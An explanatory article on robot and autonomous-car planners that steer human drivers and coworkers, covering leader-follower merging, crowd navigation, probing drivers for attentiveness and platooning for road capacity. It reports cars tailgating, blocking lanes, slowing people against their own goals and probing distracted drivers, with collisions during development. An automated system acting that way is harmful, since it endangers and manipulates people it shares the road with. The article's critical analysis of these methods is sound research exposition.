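# Robot and autonomous-vehicle planners that steer people into predictable behavior

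## Planning for a robot whose actions change what people do

Some robots and automated cars choose their movements partly to influence what people nearby do. A car may edge into a lane so that the driver behind brakes, or a robot arm may arrange objects on a table so that a coworker's reach shows which one they want. Research on such planners belongs to human-robot interaction, a branch of robotics, and much of it starts from ordinary driving.

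Suppose an automated car needs to merge left while a human driver is coming up slightly behind it in the left lane, and the gap in front of that driver is too short if nobody changes speed. Planning software that treats the other car as a moving obstacle extrapolates its path, finds no room, and waits for it to pass. Software that predicts how the driver will react to the merge may find that the driver will brake a little, leaving enough room to go. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) compares the two approaches, and the car merges behind the human driver with the obstacle model but ahead with the reaction model.

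Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, described treating other people as obstacles as the common assumption in the autonomous driving industry. This keeps the car out of their way, but it also produces cars that never get to merge on a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops, as Dragan (2017) notes in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*.

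### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move among pedestrians also face the "freezing robot problem," which Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010 and Trautman (2013) studied at length in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Without new measurements, a forecast becomes less certain at every step, so the region where each pedestrian might be grows the further ahead the robot looks. In a dense crowd, these regions soon cover every route through. The robot then stops or takes a long and sometimes dangerous detour, although a usable path typically exists.

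Trautman argues that better forecasts of each person are not enough. Even if the planner knew every pedestrian's path exactly, it would find no gap between people walking shoulder to shoulder, and the robot would go around them even though they would happily have let it through. In one cafeteria example, a robot that did not anticipate mutual adjustment hit a wall while trying to make way. People get through crowds because they yield slightly to one another, and a planner that predicts each person separately cannot represent that.

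Trautman tested robot planners over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that predicted mutual avoidance performed about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is good evidence for predicting people's reactions, but weaker support for trying to produce them. Trautman's planner forecasts how the robot and the crowd will make room for each other, and takes the robot's path from that forecast. It does not search, as some planners do, for the movement that will make people give the robot the most room.

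### The parts of the planning problem

The *state* describes the situation at one instant. In the merge, it consists of the position, speed and heading of both cars, along with the lane boundaries. An *action* is what one agent does in one time step, here a steering angle and an acceleration. Both cars' actions together determine the next state, but the planner sets only its own car's actions and can move the second car only by influencing its driver. Dragan calls this an underactuated system, an engineering term for a machine with fewer motors than ways of moving.

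A *reward* is a number that scores a state, and the planner looks for the actions that give the highest total reward over the encounter. The merging car's reward might add points for progress and subtract them for coming too close to another vehicle. In the model, the driver behind also has a reward, usually different from the car's. A *policy* is a rule that turns what an agent has observed so far into its next action. A crude example is "ease left if the gap is over ten metres, otherwise hold the lane."

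In *receding-horizon planning* the car plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, looks at what happened, and plans again. If the driver accelerates when the plan predicted braking, the next plan takes that into account. Replanning can therefore make up for a good deal of bad prediction. In an online study that Dragan summarizes, 234 participants divided the stops on a route with a simulated robot, which used a crude model that assumed they would follow the best joint plan. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed that plan after each stop the person reached than when it kept to its original plan.

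What separates the merging car from the waiting one is the *human response model*, the part of the planner that predicts what the person will do for each action the robot might take. One common version assumes that the driver will pick the best reply to the car's plan, which puts one optimization inside another. Real drivers are less exact, and many models therefore make them *noisily rational*: better actions are more likely than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward,

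P(response) ∝ exp(reward of that response to the driver).

If the driver behind can either brake or hold speed, and braking is worth 2.2 points more to that driver, the odds of braking are e^2.2 to 1, or about nine to one. The odds are even when the rewards are equal, and no finite difference makes braking certain. The scale of the rewards therefore matters as well as their ranking. If every reward were multiplied by ten, the modeled driver would almost always brake.

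Drivers also differ in ways the planner cannot observe. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over what it cannot observe, such as a 50 percent chance that the driver is attentive and a 50 percent chance that the driver is distracted. In an invented example, attentive drivers brake 90 percent of the time when a car edges toward their lane, and distracted drivers brake 20 percent of the time. If this driver brakes, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "attentive" to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 percent. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is, in bits. The 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, the updated belief has about 0.68, and certainty has 0. If the car had stayed in the middle of its own lane, both kinds of driver would have behaved the same way and the belief would not have changed.

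A *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, or MOMDP, combines these pieces into a single planning problem in which the planner sees part of the state and must infer the rest. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) use this formulation in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. The car observes where both vehicles are and what the driver just did. It cannot observe the driver's latent strategy, such as aggressive or defensive driving, or the rules by which that strategy changes in response to the car. An exact solution would account for each action's immediate payoff, what it reveals about the driver and how it affects the driver's later behavior. Such solutions become intractable as the number of dimensions grows, so practical planners drop some of these considerations, and much of the difference between methods is in which ones they drop.

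### What counts as influence

Sagheb and colleagues also formally define an influential robot policy. A new policy is influential if it has a higher expected total reward than the robot's initial policy and the person responds to it by departing from their default policy. In their example, an automated car earns reward when a nearby human driver keeps to a safe speed. The car initially plans to stay in the right lane while the human speeds along in the left. Under the new policy, it merges in front of the human, who switches to defensive driving, and the car's reward increases.

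Influence here requires that the car change a person's behavior and gain from that change. A car that startles a driver into swerving has not influenced the driver unless it gains from the swerve. Finding a shorter route is not influence either, because the car gains without changing anyone's behavior.

The formal wording doesn't quite capture the idea. It requires that the robot gain and the person change, but not that the change produce the gain, so a car that took a faster route and happened to annoy drivers along it would qualify. Also, a policy in this formalism covers every possible history, so a driver whose rule has always been "brake when somebody cuts in" does not change policy by braking. Sagheb and colleagues clearly mean to count that braking, and in their introduction they describe influence more tightly, as causing a shift in behavior that increases the robot's performance.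 Influence is best read as a change in what a person does, caused by the robot's actions, that raises the robot's expected reward.

Neither reading includes the person's own reward. The framework covers people and robots who share a goal, compete, or do some of each. In a handover task that Dragan describes, people tended to grab an object in whatever way was comfortable at that moment, even if they would have to twist an arm to put it down. The robot's reward was the person's comfort over the whole task, so it held the object in a way that made the easy grip a good one later too. In a driving experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, the researchers rewarded the automated car for slowing participants down, while participants scored points for making progress. The car slowed them at first, but the effect faded with repetition. Both robots influenced people, one to their benefit and the other against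 the score they were playing for, so showing that a robot influences someone doesn't show whether that person is better off.

### Three aims

Influence can be a by-product of task reward. The merging car is rewarded for getting where it is going, and its response model predicts that drivers will brake, so its search can find a plan that slows them down without being instructed to. Sadigh and colleagues report that, without hand-coded signals, their car merged in front of a driver, blocked two lanes so that a driver moved to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other car went first. Influence is not always a by-product, however. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes planning for efficiency from planning for a specific effect, such as getting a person to change lanes. In the second case, the designer writes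 the effect into the reward, and the optimization finds only the means of producing it. This case still belongs under this heading because the change in behavior is the task itself or a step toward it.

A robot can also influence a person in order to learn something. For example, a car may edge toward the next lane to find out whether the driver there is attentive or distracted, since the two react differently. The planner's objective includes a bonus for actions expected to reduce the entropy of its belief about the driver, so seeing whether the driver brakes is useful even if the car doesn't need the gap. In the 2018 work, this kind of probing significantly outperformed passive observation.

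The remaining aim is predictability itself. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, add a stability reward, which the robot receives when its partner's strategy stays the same from one encounter to the next. Tung, Luebbers and colleagues (2024), in *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration*, have a robot rearrange objects and project virtual obstacles onto a shared workspace before the work starts, and they score each layout by how well an observer could guess the person's next goal. Both teams hope that more predictable people will make for better teamwork, but their objectives reward predictability directly. A robot with a separate stability reward may therefore accept a lower task reward overall in exchange for a steadier partner, which a planner that maximizes only task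 reward has no reason to do.

An onlooker often could not tell these aims apart. A car that drifts half a metre to the left might be claiming a gap, testing whether another driver is awake, or, with a suitable reward, keeping a regular commuter in the habit of yielding. The car's objective differs in each case, and this affects what it does next. A car that is testing the driver has little reason to repeat the drift once its belief about the driver has settled.

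### Three senses of "predictable"

The word "predictable" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it means *low variance*, where a person makes the same movement in much the same way each time. People do this for one another even when no robot is involved. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* cites experiments by Vesper and colleagues in which participants who had very little information about a partner's timing made their own timing more regular.

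Elsewhere, "predictable" means that an observer can infer the person's *goal* early in the movement. Roboticists call this legibility, and it can conflict with moving as expected. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed this conflict in robots, reserving "predictable" for motion that matches what an observer expects. When two bottles stand side by side, the expected reach is the direct one, but for much of its length it could end at either bottle. An arm that swings wide to the right shows sooner that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle, but its path is less expected. A human reach can also be smooth, practised and almost identical every time without revealing its target until the last moment. Tung and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by changing the table setup so that a person's natural path also reveals the goal early. The person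 can still choose any goal and switch midway.

The last sense concerns *strategy across encounters*. In Wang and colleagues' beach volleyball example, a ball drops between two teammates, and one of them keeps switching between going for it and holding back. Each choice may be familiar, but the teammate's last choice is little help in predicting the next one, so the stability reward compares each strategy only with the one just before it. A person's strategy can be stable even when their movements vary a lot. A driver who always lets merging cars in has a stable strategy, even if they brake hard on some days and gently on others.

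When a person's movements vary little, a planner can learn them from fewer examples and leave smaller safety margins around its forecasts. If the robot can guess the person's goal early, it has time to start on something else or get out of the way. If the person's strategy stays the same between encounters, the robot can reuse what it learned and work out a good response without having to learn how the strategy changes.

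## Planning with a prediction of how the driver will respond

A car planning to merge needs a separate forecast for each merge it considers, because the driver behind will react differently to a slow drift than to an abrupt cut-in. In their 2016 paper, Sadigh and colleagues derived these forecasts from an estimate of drivers' rewards, which represent what drivers want. Given a driver's reward, the planner can calculate which reaction to each merge would suit that driver best. Sadigh's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes the method and experiments at length.

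### Learning a driver's reward

Before the car meets any drivers, Sadigh models a driver's reward as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The closeness penalty extends further in front of and behind the other car than to its sides, because ten metres is a short following distance but a large gap between cars side by side. Sadigh chose the features by hand and learned only the weights from data.

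*Inverse reinforcement learning* finds those weights by using recordings of a person's behavior to estimate the reward that person seems to pursue. Here the algorithm applies the noisily rational model to whole paths instead of single responses, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. Suppose the recorded driver kept slowing down to avoid passing close to another car. If speed had far more weight than closeness, those recordings would be improbable, so the algorithm gives closeness more weight. Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so there are too many possible paths to list and compare. Sadigh used a variant that handles continuous actions and works even when the recorded paths are only locally optimal, meaning better than small variations on the same maneuver.

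The recordings came from one person, who drove in a simulator among automated cars on precomputed routes. The planner uses that person's weights for every driver it meets. Sadigh acknowledges that the method relies heavily on this assumption, and later had the car estimate each driver's weights during the encounter.

### One optimization inside another

Let x be the current state, a the sequence of steering and acceleration commands the car is considering for the next few time steps, and h a sequence the driver might carry out over the same steps. D(x, a, h) is the driver's total reward over those steps, and C(x, a, h) is the car's. The predicted reply to a is whatever serves the driver best if the car does a:

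reply(a) = the h that maximizes D(x, a, h).

The car looks for the plan that earns it the most, given that reply:

best plan = the a that maximizes C(x, a, reply(a)).

Because reply(a) appears inside the car's problem, the planner has to solve the driver's problem again for every candidate it evaluates. To keep the number of candidates down, it starts from one plan and improves it by following the gradient, which measures how much C changes with a small change in each command. A change in the commands can affect the car's reward directly, for instance by bringing the car closer to the lane it wants. It can also act through the driver, who will brake a little more or a little less:

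dC/da = ∂C/∂a + (∂C/∂h) × (d reply/da).

The difficult part is d reply/da, the rate at which the driver's reply changes with the car's plan, since reply(a) comes out of an optimization and has no formula to differentiate. Sadigh gets around this with implicit differentiation. At the driver's best reply, no small change in h can raise D, so ∂D/∂h = 0. If a changes slightly, the driver moves to a new best reply and the condition still holds. Differentiating it with respect to a therefore gives

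(∂²D/∂h²) × (d reply/da) + ∂²D/∂h∂a = 0,

and so

d reply/da = −(∂²D/∂h²)⁻¹ × (∂²D/∂h∂a).

For whole sequences of commands these derivatives are matrices, but an invented example with single numbers shows how the formula works. Let a be how far the car edges into the lane and h how hard the driver brakes, with D = −h² − (a − h)². This driver dislikes braking and also dislikes intrusion that braking has not offset. Then ∂²D/∂h² = −4 and ∂²D/∂h∂a = 2, so d reply/da = 1/2, and the driver brakes half a unit harder for each further unit of intrusion. If the car gains from the braking, this part of the gradient favors edging in further.

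A planner that set d reply/da to zero would still predict the driver's reaction and plan around it, but when adjusting its plan, it would no longer account for how the adjustment changes that reaction.

The derivation requires a smooth reward for the driver. The search finds only a local optimum, the best plan near the starting plan. Sadigh runs it with L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine that approximates second derivatives as it runs, and computes plans in close to real time. The car then carries out the first command and replans.

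### Why the driver only follows

A fuller model would let the driver try to influence the car too. Each would then choose a plan that takes the other's into account, and the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of plans where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

Sadigh and Dragan give similar reasons for not solving this game. The computation is prohibitive even when the cars have a limited set of positions and actions, and Sadigh knew of no method for continuous ones. The game can also have many equilibria, and the car can't determine from the mathematics which one the other driver has in mind. Finally, people don't seem to solve games in everyday tasks, so the solution might predict their behavior badly even if a computer could find it.

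Even an ordinary merge has two equilibria. In one, the car goes and the driver brakes. Neither gains by switching, because the driver would risk a crash by holding speed and the car would give up a free gap by waiting. In the other, the car waits and the driver holds speed, and again neither gains by switching.

Sadigh replaces the full game with a *leader-follower* or *Stackelberg* game, in which one player commits to an action first and the other picks the best reply to it. Making the car the leader settles who goes first, because the driver's best reply to a car that is already merging is to brake. But this result depends on the assumption that the car leads, and a driver who expects the car to give way may hold speed instead.

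The driver also cannot see the car's plan. Sadigh first supposes that drivers extrapolate it from the car's past actions, but then gives the modeled driver the true plan, arguing that the horizon is short enough for a person to guess what comes next. Sadigh expects this approximation to be useful in everyday driving but to fail in adversarial encounters.

### A merge in numbers

Suppose a car gains 2 points by waiting. If it merges, it gains 5 points if the driver behind brakes and loses 100 if the driver does not. A planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle predicts that it will keep the same speed even if the planner's car merges, so the planner expects to lose 100 points by merging and waits. A planner that predicts with certainty that the driver will brake expects 5 points from merging and 2 from waiting, so it merges.

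If p is the probability that the driver does not brake, the expected value of merging is

5(1 − p) − 100p = 5 − 105p,

which is more than 2 only if p is below 3/105, or about 0.029. The driver has to brake more than 97 times in 100 for the merge to pay. Merging gains the car only 3 points over waiting, so the threshold depends mostly on how bad a failed merge is. If a failed merge cost 1,000 points, p would have to be below about 0.003.

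The best-reply model does not include p, the probability that the driver brakes. If braking is worth just 0.1 points more to the driver than holding speed, braking is the best reply and the planner merges. A noisily rational driver with the same rewards would brake only about 52 percent of the time, and merging would be worth about −45 points. Merging would be worthwhile only if that driver preferred braking by more than about 3.5 points.

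Replanning reduces this problem somewhat, because a car that has started to merge can pull back if it detects in time that the other driver isn't braking. The probability also differs between drivers, which is a reason to find out what the other driver is like before committing. A 2020 illustration by Sadigh shows the automated car avoiding the merge when it senses that the driver is distracted.

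### What the cars did, and to whom

Sadigh tried the planner on a simulated driver and then on people. Ten participants, two women and eight men, drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All had a license and at least two years of driving experience. In the control condition, the automated car had a reward much like the one learned from the recorded driver, which favored speed and penalized collisions. In the experimental condition, Sadigh added a term that rewarded a specific behavior by the participant, then measured whether the participant did it.

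| Situation | Term added to the car's reward | What the car did | Result with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, cars in separate lanes | Minus the square of the participant's speed | Merged in front | Lower squared speed, F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Highway, car ahead in the same lane | The participant's position to the left, or to the right | Blocked two lanes | Position shifted as intended, F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001; left p < 0.0001, right p < 0.001 against control |
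| Intersection | A reward if the participant crosses first | Backed up slightly | More participants crossed first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The automated car backs up because its planner predicts that this will lead the human driver to cross. The planner's model penalizes the driver for being close to the other car, so retreating lowers the penalty for crossing until crossing becomes the driver's best reply. The planner has no concept of a polite gesture, but Dragan notes that backing up effectively works as a signal to the human driver.

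In all three situations, Sadigh specified the effect on the participant, and the optimization determined only how the car would produce it. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) makes this point about the slowing case, and argues that a reward for the car's own goals is more intuitive than one that encodes the other driver's behavior. The 2016 car sometimes influences people without such a target. Sadigh and colleagues report that it also merges in front of a driver just to reach its own goal faster.

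The participants moved in the intended direction but did not match the simulated driver exactly, as expected, since the model was trained on someone else's driving. The test statistics imply well over a hundred observations in each situation, all from the same ten people. The study is good evidence that the car could repeatedly produce these effects in a simulator, but much weaker evidence of how many drivers would react this way.

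### More efficient than what?

Accounts of the user study differ on what it compared, so it may not show that predicting reactions makes a car more efficient. Sadigh's thesis, the most detailed account, defines the control condition by its reward, which lacks the added term. Dragan describes the baseline as a car that treats the person as an obstacle, and Sadigh's 2020 overview describes it as a car that does not use a model of the human. If the cars differed in their rewards, as in the thesis, the results show that a car designed to slow people down can do so, but they do not show how much it gained from the response model alone.

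In the 2018 journal version, Sadigh and colleagues report that a car planning with the learned response model is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle. That baseline is easy to beat, because the obstacle planner gives up gaps that any driver would have opened. A car could do better just by expecting ordinary yielding, as Trautman's crowd planner did, without searching for movements that make drivers yield more. Comparing the 2018 planner with one that only expects ordinary yielding would show what the search adds.

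The efficiency gain also goes to the automated car. In the highway scenario, participants had not travelled as far when the car merged in front of them. The car can reach its destination sooner even if the two vehicles together are no more efficient.

### Planning several seconds ahead

A driver can plausibly guess what another car will do in the next half second, but this is much less plausible over five seconds. Overtaking takes several seconds, though, and a planner with a very short horizon may never start because the benefit comes after the period it plans for. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by dividing the work between two planners.

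The *strategic planner* solves a simplified game that covers five seconds in half-second steps. It leaves out most of the physics and describes the two cars with three or four numbers, such as the gap between them and their relative speed, instead of the eight needed for a full description. It works backward from the end of the five seconds. For each situation on a grid, it calculates how likely the driver is to respond in each possible way to each of the car's actions, and what each action is worth given those responses. The driver in this game is noisily rational and reacts only to the car's current action. Neither side knows the other's whole plan, and both can keep adjusting.

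The result is a table of the long-run value of each situation, covering about 74,000 situations in the simpler version and 227,000 in the more detailed one. The *tactical planner* chooses the precise steering and acceleration for the next half second, scoring each option by its immediate value plus the table's value for the situation it leads to. A movement that gains nothing immediately can score well because it puts the car in a good position to overtake. Fisac and colleagues computed the tables in advance, and a real car would need them for many kinds of road.

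They compared the two-level planner with the tactical planner alone, using a simulated driver on a two-lane highway. When the automated car started ahead of the driver in the next lane, both planners merged, but the tactical planner did so slowly. When it started behind, the tactical planner overtook but never moved into the driver's lane, while the two-level planner completed the merge. When both cars started in the same lane, the tactical planner accelerated, braked and stayed behind. With the simpler table, the car changed lanes, passed at up to 39.94 metres per second, nearly five above its target speed, and moved back.

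The more detailed table accounts for the driver changing lanes, and with it the car found another strategy, tailgating, which no one had programmed. The car drove up close behind the driver, predicting that this would make the driver move over, and changed lanes itself only if that failed. Its reward included preferences for the left lane and for being ahead of the driver, and a target speed slightly higher than the driver's. Fisac and colleagues point out that solving the game does not by itself make a car aggressive, since a designer can penalize the car for making others maneuver abruptly.

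To test whether the improvement came just from looking further ahead, the researchers extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several different paths, which made it too slow for real driving. It still could not complete the overtaking maneuver. Against a driver who held a constant 24 metres per second, it braked abruptly and stayed behind, because at every step it predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible. The longer horizon made the old assumption less realistic, because the modeled driver now knew the car's plan two seconds in advance and adapted to it, but the simulated driver did not.

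Fisac and colleagues tested the influence term from the 2016 gradient, d reply/da, which they had otherwise set to zero in the tactical planner. With the term included, the car that started behind the driver tried to merge before it had finished overtaking, and the two cars collided. In other situations the term made no difference. They concluded that leaving it out was better, and doing so also saved a lot of computation. The collision is the standoff from the leader-follower game, in which the car commits because it predicts that the driver will make room, but the driver carries on. It happened in simulation, so it reveals a fault in the planner's reasoning but does not show how often the fault would matter on a road.

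A further test varied how much the strategic planner relied on its model of the driver. It multiplied the driver's rewards by a number before calculating the probabilities, so a smaller number made the predicted driver more erratic. At 1 the car overtook, and below 0.3 it stayed behind. The invented merge example shows the same effect. If the driver prefers braking by four points, the chance that the driver doesn't brake is about 1.8 percent, and merging is worth 3.1, more than waiting. Multiplying the driver's rewards by 0.3 raises that chance to about 23 percent and lowers the value of merging to −19.

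### Making room on the whole road

Automated cars might also influence drivers for the benefit of traffic as a whole. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) assumes that an automated car can follow another automated car closely, forming a *platoon*, but has to keep a normal distance behind a human driver. On a mixed road, human drivers between the automated cars prevent many of these short gaps from forming. If the automated cars could get those drivers to move, more vehicles would fit on the road.

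Suppose a fraction α of the cars in a lane are automated. If the order is random, the chance that a car and the one in front of it are both automated is α², so that is the share of short gaps. If all the automated cars drive together, the share is nearly α. A car of length L then takes up, on average,

random order: L + α² × (short gap) + (1 − α²) × (normal gap)

one platoon: L + α × (short gap) + (1 − α) × (normal gap).

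Lazar and colleagues give a realistic example with a car length of 4, a normal gap of 30 and a short gap of 11. If half the cars are automated, each car takes up 29.25 on average in random order and 24.5 when the automated cars form a single platoon, so the lane holds about 19 percent more cars with the platoon.

They prove that the best arrangement can at most double capacity compared with a random mix in every lane, and only in the limit where cars have no length and platoons have no gaps. With realistic values, the gain is at most about 20 percent. Much of this comes from sorting the cars by lane so that at most one lane is mixed. With the same values, their formula for a two-lane road shows that reordering the cars within the mixed lane adds at most about 9 percent to the capacity of the best lane assignment. A 20 percent gain in capacity would still cut congestion delay roughly in half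 in a common traffic model where that delay grows with the fourth power of flow relative to capacity.

To reach such an arrangement, the automated cars first move to their assigned lanes. They use the 2016 nested optimization to merge into gaps that will open only if someone brakes. In lanes reserved for automated cars, each one then looks for a human driver behind it and tries to make that driver move to the right, typically by slowing down. Finally, the automated cars in the remaining mixed lane join up. Each car considers its influence on one driver at a time and treats everyone else's movements as fixed.

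All these gains are theoretical, and the only test was a simulation of 20 cars on two lanes over 200 time steps. The simulated human drivers maximized rewards taken from the 2016 work, so they behaved much as the planner expected. Capacity was generally between the random baseline and the theoretical maximum. It was closer to the maximum when few cars were automated and closer to the baseline when many were, which Lazar and colleagues attribute to planning for one pair of cars at a time. They also warn that differences among real drivers could change the results considerably.

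The capacity formula also ignores the delay caused by rearranging the cars, because it counts how many fit on a road when all of them are already travelling at normal speed. Automated cars slow down sharply in front of people to make them leave the lane. A road operator would want to subtract the time those drivers lose, and to know how quickly cars entering and leaving the road undo the arrangement.

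### Game-based planners since then

Leader-follower planning is now one of several game-based approaches. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys planners for highways, on-ramps, roundabouts, intersections without signals, and racing. Early highway planners used Stackelberg (leader-follower) games for following and changing lanes, and the survey also connects these games with merging, roundabouts, and overtaking in races. It points to Bayesian games, in which each player acts on a belief about the other, for encounters where the car cannot tell what kind of driver it faces. At intersections without signals, *level-k* models can replace an equilibrium. They assume that drivers reason only a few steps into what the other will do.

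These alternatives relax the 2016 planner's assumptions that the driver's reward is known and that the driver only reacts to the car. Researchers have also combined game theory with machine learning so that the car can adapt to different conditions. Much of this work takes place in simulation, and Lin and Tian say that realism and robust performance in varied traffic remain significant challenges. Realism is especially important for planners that rely on influence, because a simulated driver built from the planner's own response model will brake whenever the planner predicts it will.

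## Actions chosen to make a person reveal a goal or a driving style

A car that only watches a driver may learn little about how that driver will react to a merge, because drivers who would react very differently can look the same while everyone stays in lane. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car instead provokes a small reaction by nudging toward the next lane, braking slightly in front of someone or inching into an intersection, and learns from what the driver does.

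### A reward for information

Let φ be the driver's hidden trait, here attentive or distracted, and b the car's belief about it. After each step the car applies Bayes' rule,

new b(φ) ∝ b(φ) × P(driver's action | situation, car's action, φ),

where the noisily rational model supplies the probability. The car's reward for the step is

[H(b) − H(new b)] + λ × task reward,

where H is entropy and λ sets how much the task counts. The task reward includes avoiding collisions, so the car still has a reason to keep its distance while it probes.

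The planner has to score a nudge before the driver reacts. For each driver type, it uses the nested optimization to find that type's best response, then computes the belief it would hold after observing that response. It averages the entropies of these updated beliefs, weighting each by the current probability of that driver type. A nudge scores well if the two types would respond to it differently.

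Sadigh and colleagues modeled attentive and distracted drivers with one reward learned from recorded driving, giving the attentive driver a high weight on avoiding collisions and the distracted driver a lower one. The lower weight makes the modeled driver hold speed when a car edges in, much as a distracted person would, although people looking at their phones do not care less about crashing.

### A nudge in numbers

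In the earlier example, the two types are equally likely, and a nudge makes attentive drivers brake with probability 0.9 and distracted ones with probability 0.2. If both types brake half the time when the car stays in its lane, staying there gives the car no information about the driver's type.

- The driver brakes with probability 0.55, which leaves 0.68 bits of entropy, as before.
- The driver does not brake with probability 0.45. The chance of "attentive" falls to 11 percent, leaving 0.50 bits.

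After the nudge, the average entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.60 bits, so the nudge yields about 0.40 bits of information.

The chance that the driver will brake is 55 percent with the nudge and 50 percent without it, so the car can hardly predict braking in either case. Knowing the driver's type would improve the prediction only with the nudge, when it would cut the uncertainty about braking from 0.99 bits to an average of 0.60, a difference of the same 0.40 bits. A probing car therefore looks for a moment when it cannot predict the driver's next action but could if it knew the driver's type. Later actions then become easier to predict because the car has learned about the driver, not because the driver has become steadier. If the driver brakes at the first nudge, the chance of braking at a second rises from 55 to 77 percent. If the driver doesn't brake,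 it falls to 28 percent.

A second nudge yields only about 0.21 bits on average, because the first has already reduced the car's uncertainty. If each nudge lowers the task reward by 0.1 points and λ is 3, the first nudge is worth making because its 0.40 bits exceed the weighted loss of 0.30, but the second is not. If λ is 1, the car nudges at least twice, and if λ is 5, it never does. The choice of λ determines how much probing a driver must tolerate, and Sadigh and colleagues set it by experiment.

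The entropy term also rewards information the car can't use. A car about to take the next exit gains little by learning whether the driver beside it is attentive, but it receives the same bonus as a car that needs to merge. Under an exact solution to the planning problem, the car would probe only when the answer could improve its later choices enough to outweigh the reward lost by probing. Sadigh and colleagues claim only to estimate the driver's state better, not to solve that problem. In the 2018 journal version, they also analyzed the effect on the car's actual reward and reported that probing improves efficiency.

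### Telling phone users from attentive drivers

Eight people aged 21 to 26, two women and six men, drove in the same kind of simulator as the merging study. Each encountered both a probing car and a passive one, once while watching the road and once while playing a game on a phone. The passive car avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever the driver did. The probing car also had the information reward.

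Compared with the passive car, the probing car gave "attentive" a higher probability when the driver was attentive and a lower one when the driver was distracted (p < 0.0001 for each contrast). It could better distinguish the two groups because attentive drivers tended to slow down and let it go when it inched into the intersection, while both groups behaved similarly around the passive car. Averaged across the probing and passive cars, the probability of "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones (F = 3080.3, p < 0.0001).

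The direction of the effect is believable, but the F statistic is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the analysis used successive readings of the car's belief from each drive, which are not independent. The task was also fairly easy, since the car had only two types to choose from and the researchers had asked participants to behave like one or the other.

### What a probe costs the driver

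Probing is most dangerous to distracted drivers, the ones it is meant to detect, because they may keep going toward a car that has just moved closer. An attentive driver brakes and loses a moment. In the study, the car backed off once it estimated that the driver was probably distracted. It returned to its own lane, braked less sharply or stopped at the intersection, and sometimes reversed to make room. This did not always work during development. Sadigh reports in the thesis that a reward trading off safety against reaching a goal sometimes brought the car dangerously close to the other vehicle and even led to collisions.

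The planner's objective does not include a driver's annoyance or lost time unless the designer adds a term for it. Sadigh and colleagues had not tested whether people accept being probed, and they warn that some may react badly. They also note that probing might change the trait it measures, for instance by making a defensive driver more aggressive.

The method assumes that the trait stays fixed, so the car can be slow to detect a change, even one it didn't cause. Suppose the car in the numerical example assigns a 99 percent probability to a driver being attentive, and the driver then picks up a phone. Each nudge that the driver ignores multiplies the odds of "distracted" by eight, so the driver has to ignore three in a row before the car's estimate favors distraction.

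Some probes help the person. In a simulation in the thesis, the car's planner chose actions that would reveal whether the driver alongside meant to move into the car's lane. It made the car slow down and shift away, because a driver who wanted to merge would then start to do so. The driver completed the merge sooner than with a passive car, although the car's reward did not favor helping.

### Probing for a preferred speed

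*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaces the fall in entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the car's current belief and the belief it expects to hold after the probe. This divergence measures how far apart the two beliefs are by comparing each with their average. An observation that moves a belief from 90/10 to 50/50 raises its entropy, but it counts as progress under this measure because it weakens a belief the car held fairly strongly.

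In the main example, a car travels at 20 metres per second ahead of a human driver who prefers 25. If the car is passive, the driver matches its speed, and the car's planner infers that the driver doesn't want to go faster. A probing car alternates between five seconds of observing and five seconds of probing. After 50 seconds, its best estimate of the driver's preferred speed is 23.56 metres per second, compared with 19.86 for the passive car. The probing car then uses this estimate to influence the driver again, slowing down beside a gap in the faster lane so that the driver moves over. The driver's speed rises by about 20 percent.

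The test used a simulated driver and no human participants. The driver followed a standard car-following formula instead of the planner's own model, which makes the test less circular than many. But the formula did not account for the annoyance a person might feel when the car ahead keeps changing speed.

### Critical decision points

In a shared task, a robot may need to know a person's goal more than their temperament. Pancakes and muffins both start with batter, so a robot helping in the kitchen can watch several steps without learning which one the cook is making. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers the person toward *critical decision points*, states where the next action depends on the person's goal.

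The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each goal g, a bank of policies describing different ways a person might pursue it. Averaging the policies in a bank gives π_g(a | s), the probability that someone with goal g takes action a in state s. In the cooking task, this probability also depends on the actions so far. All goals start out equally likely, and after each action the robot updates its belief:

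new b(g) ∝ π_g(a | s) × b(g).

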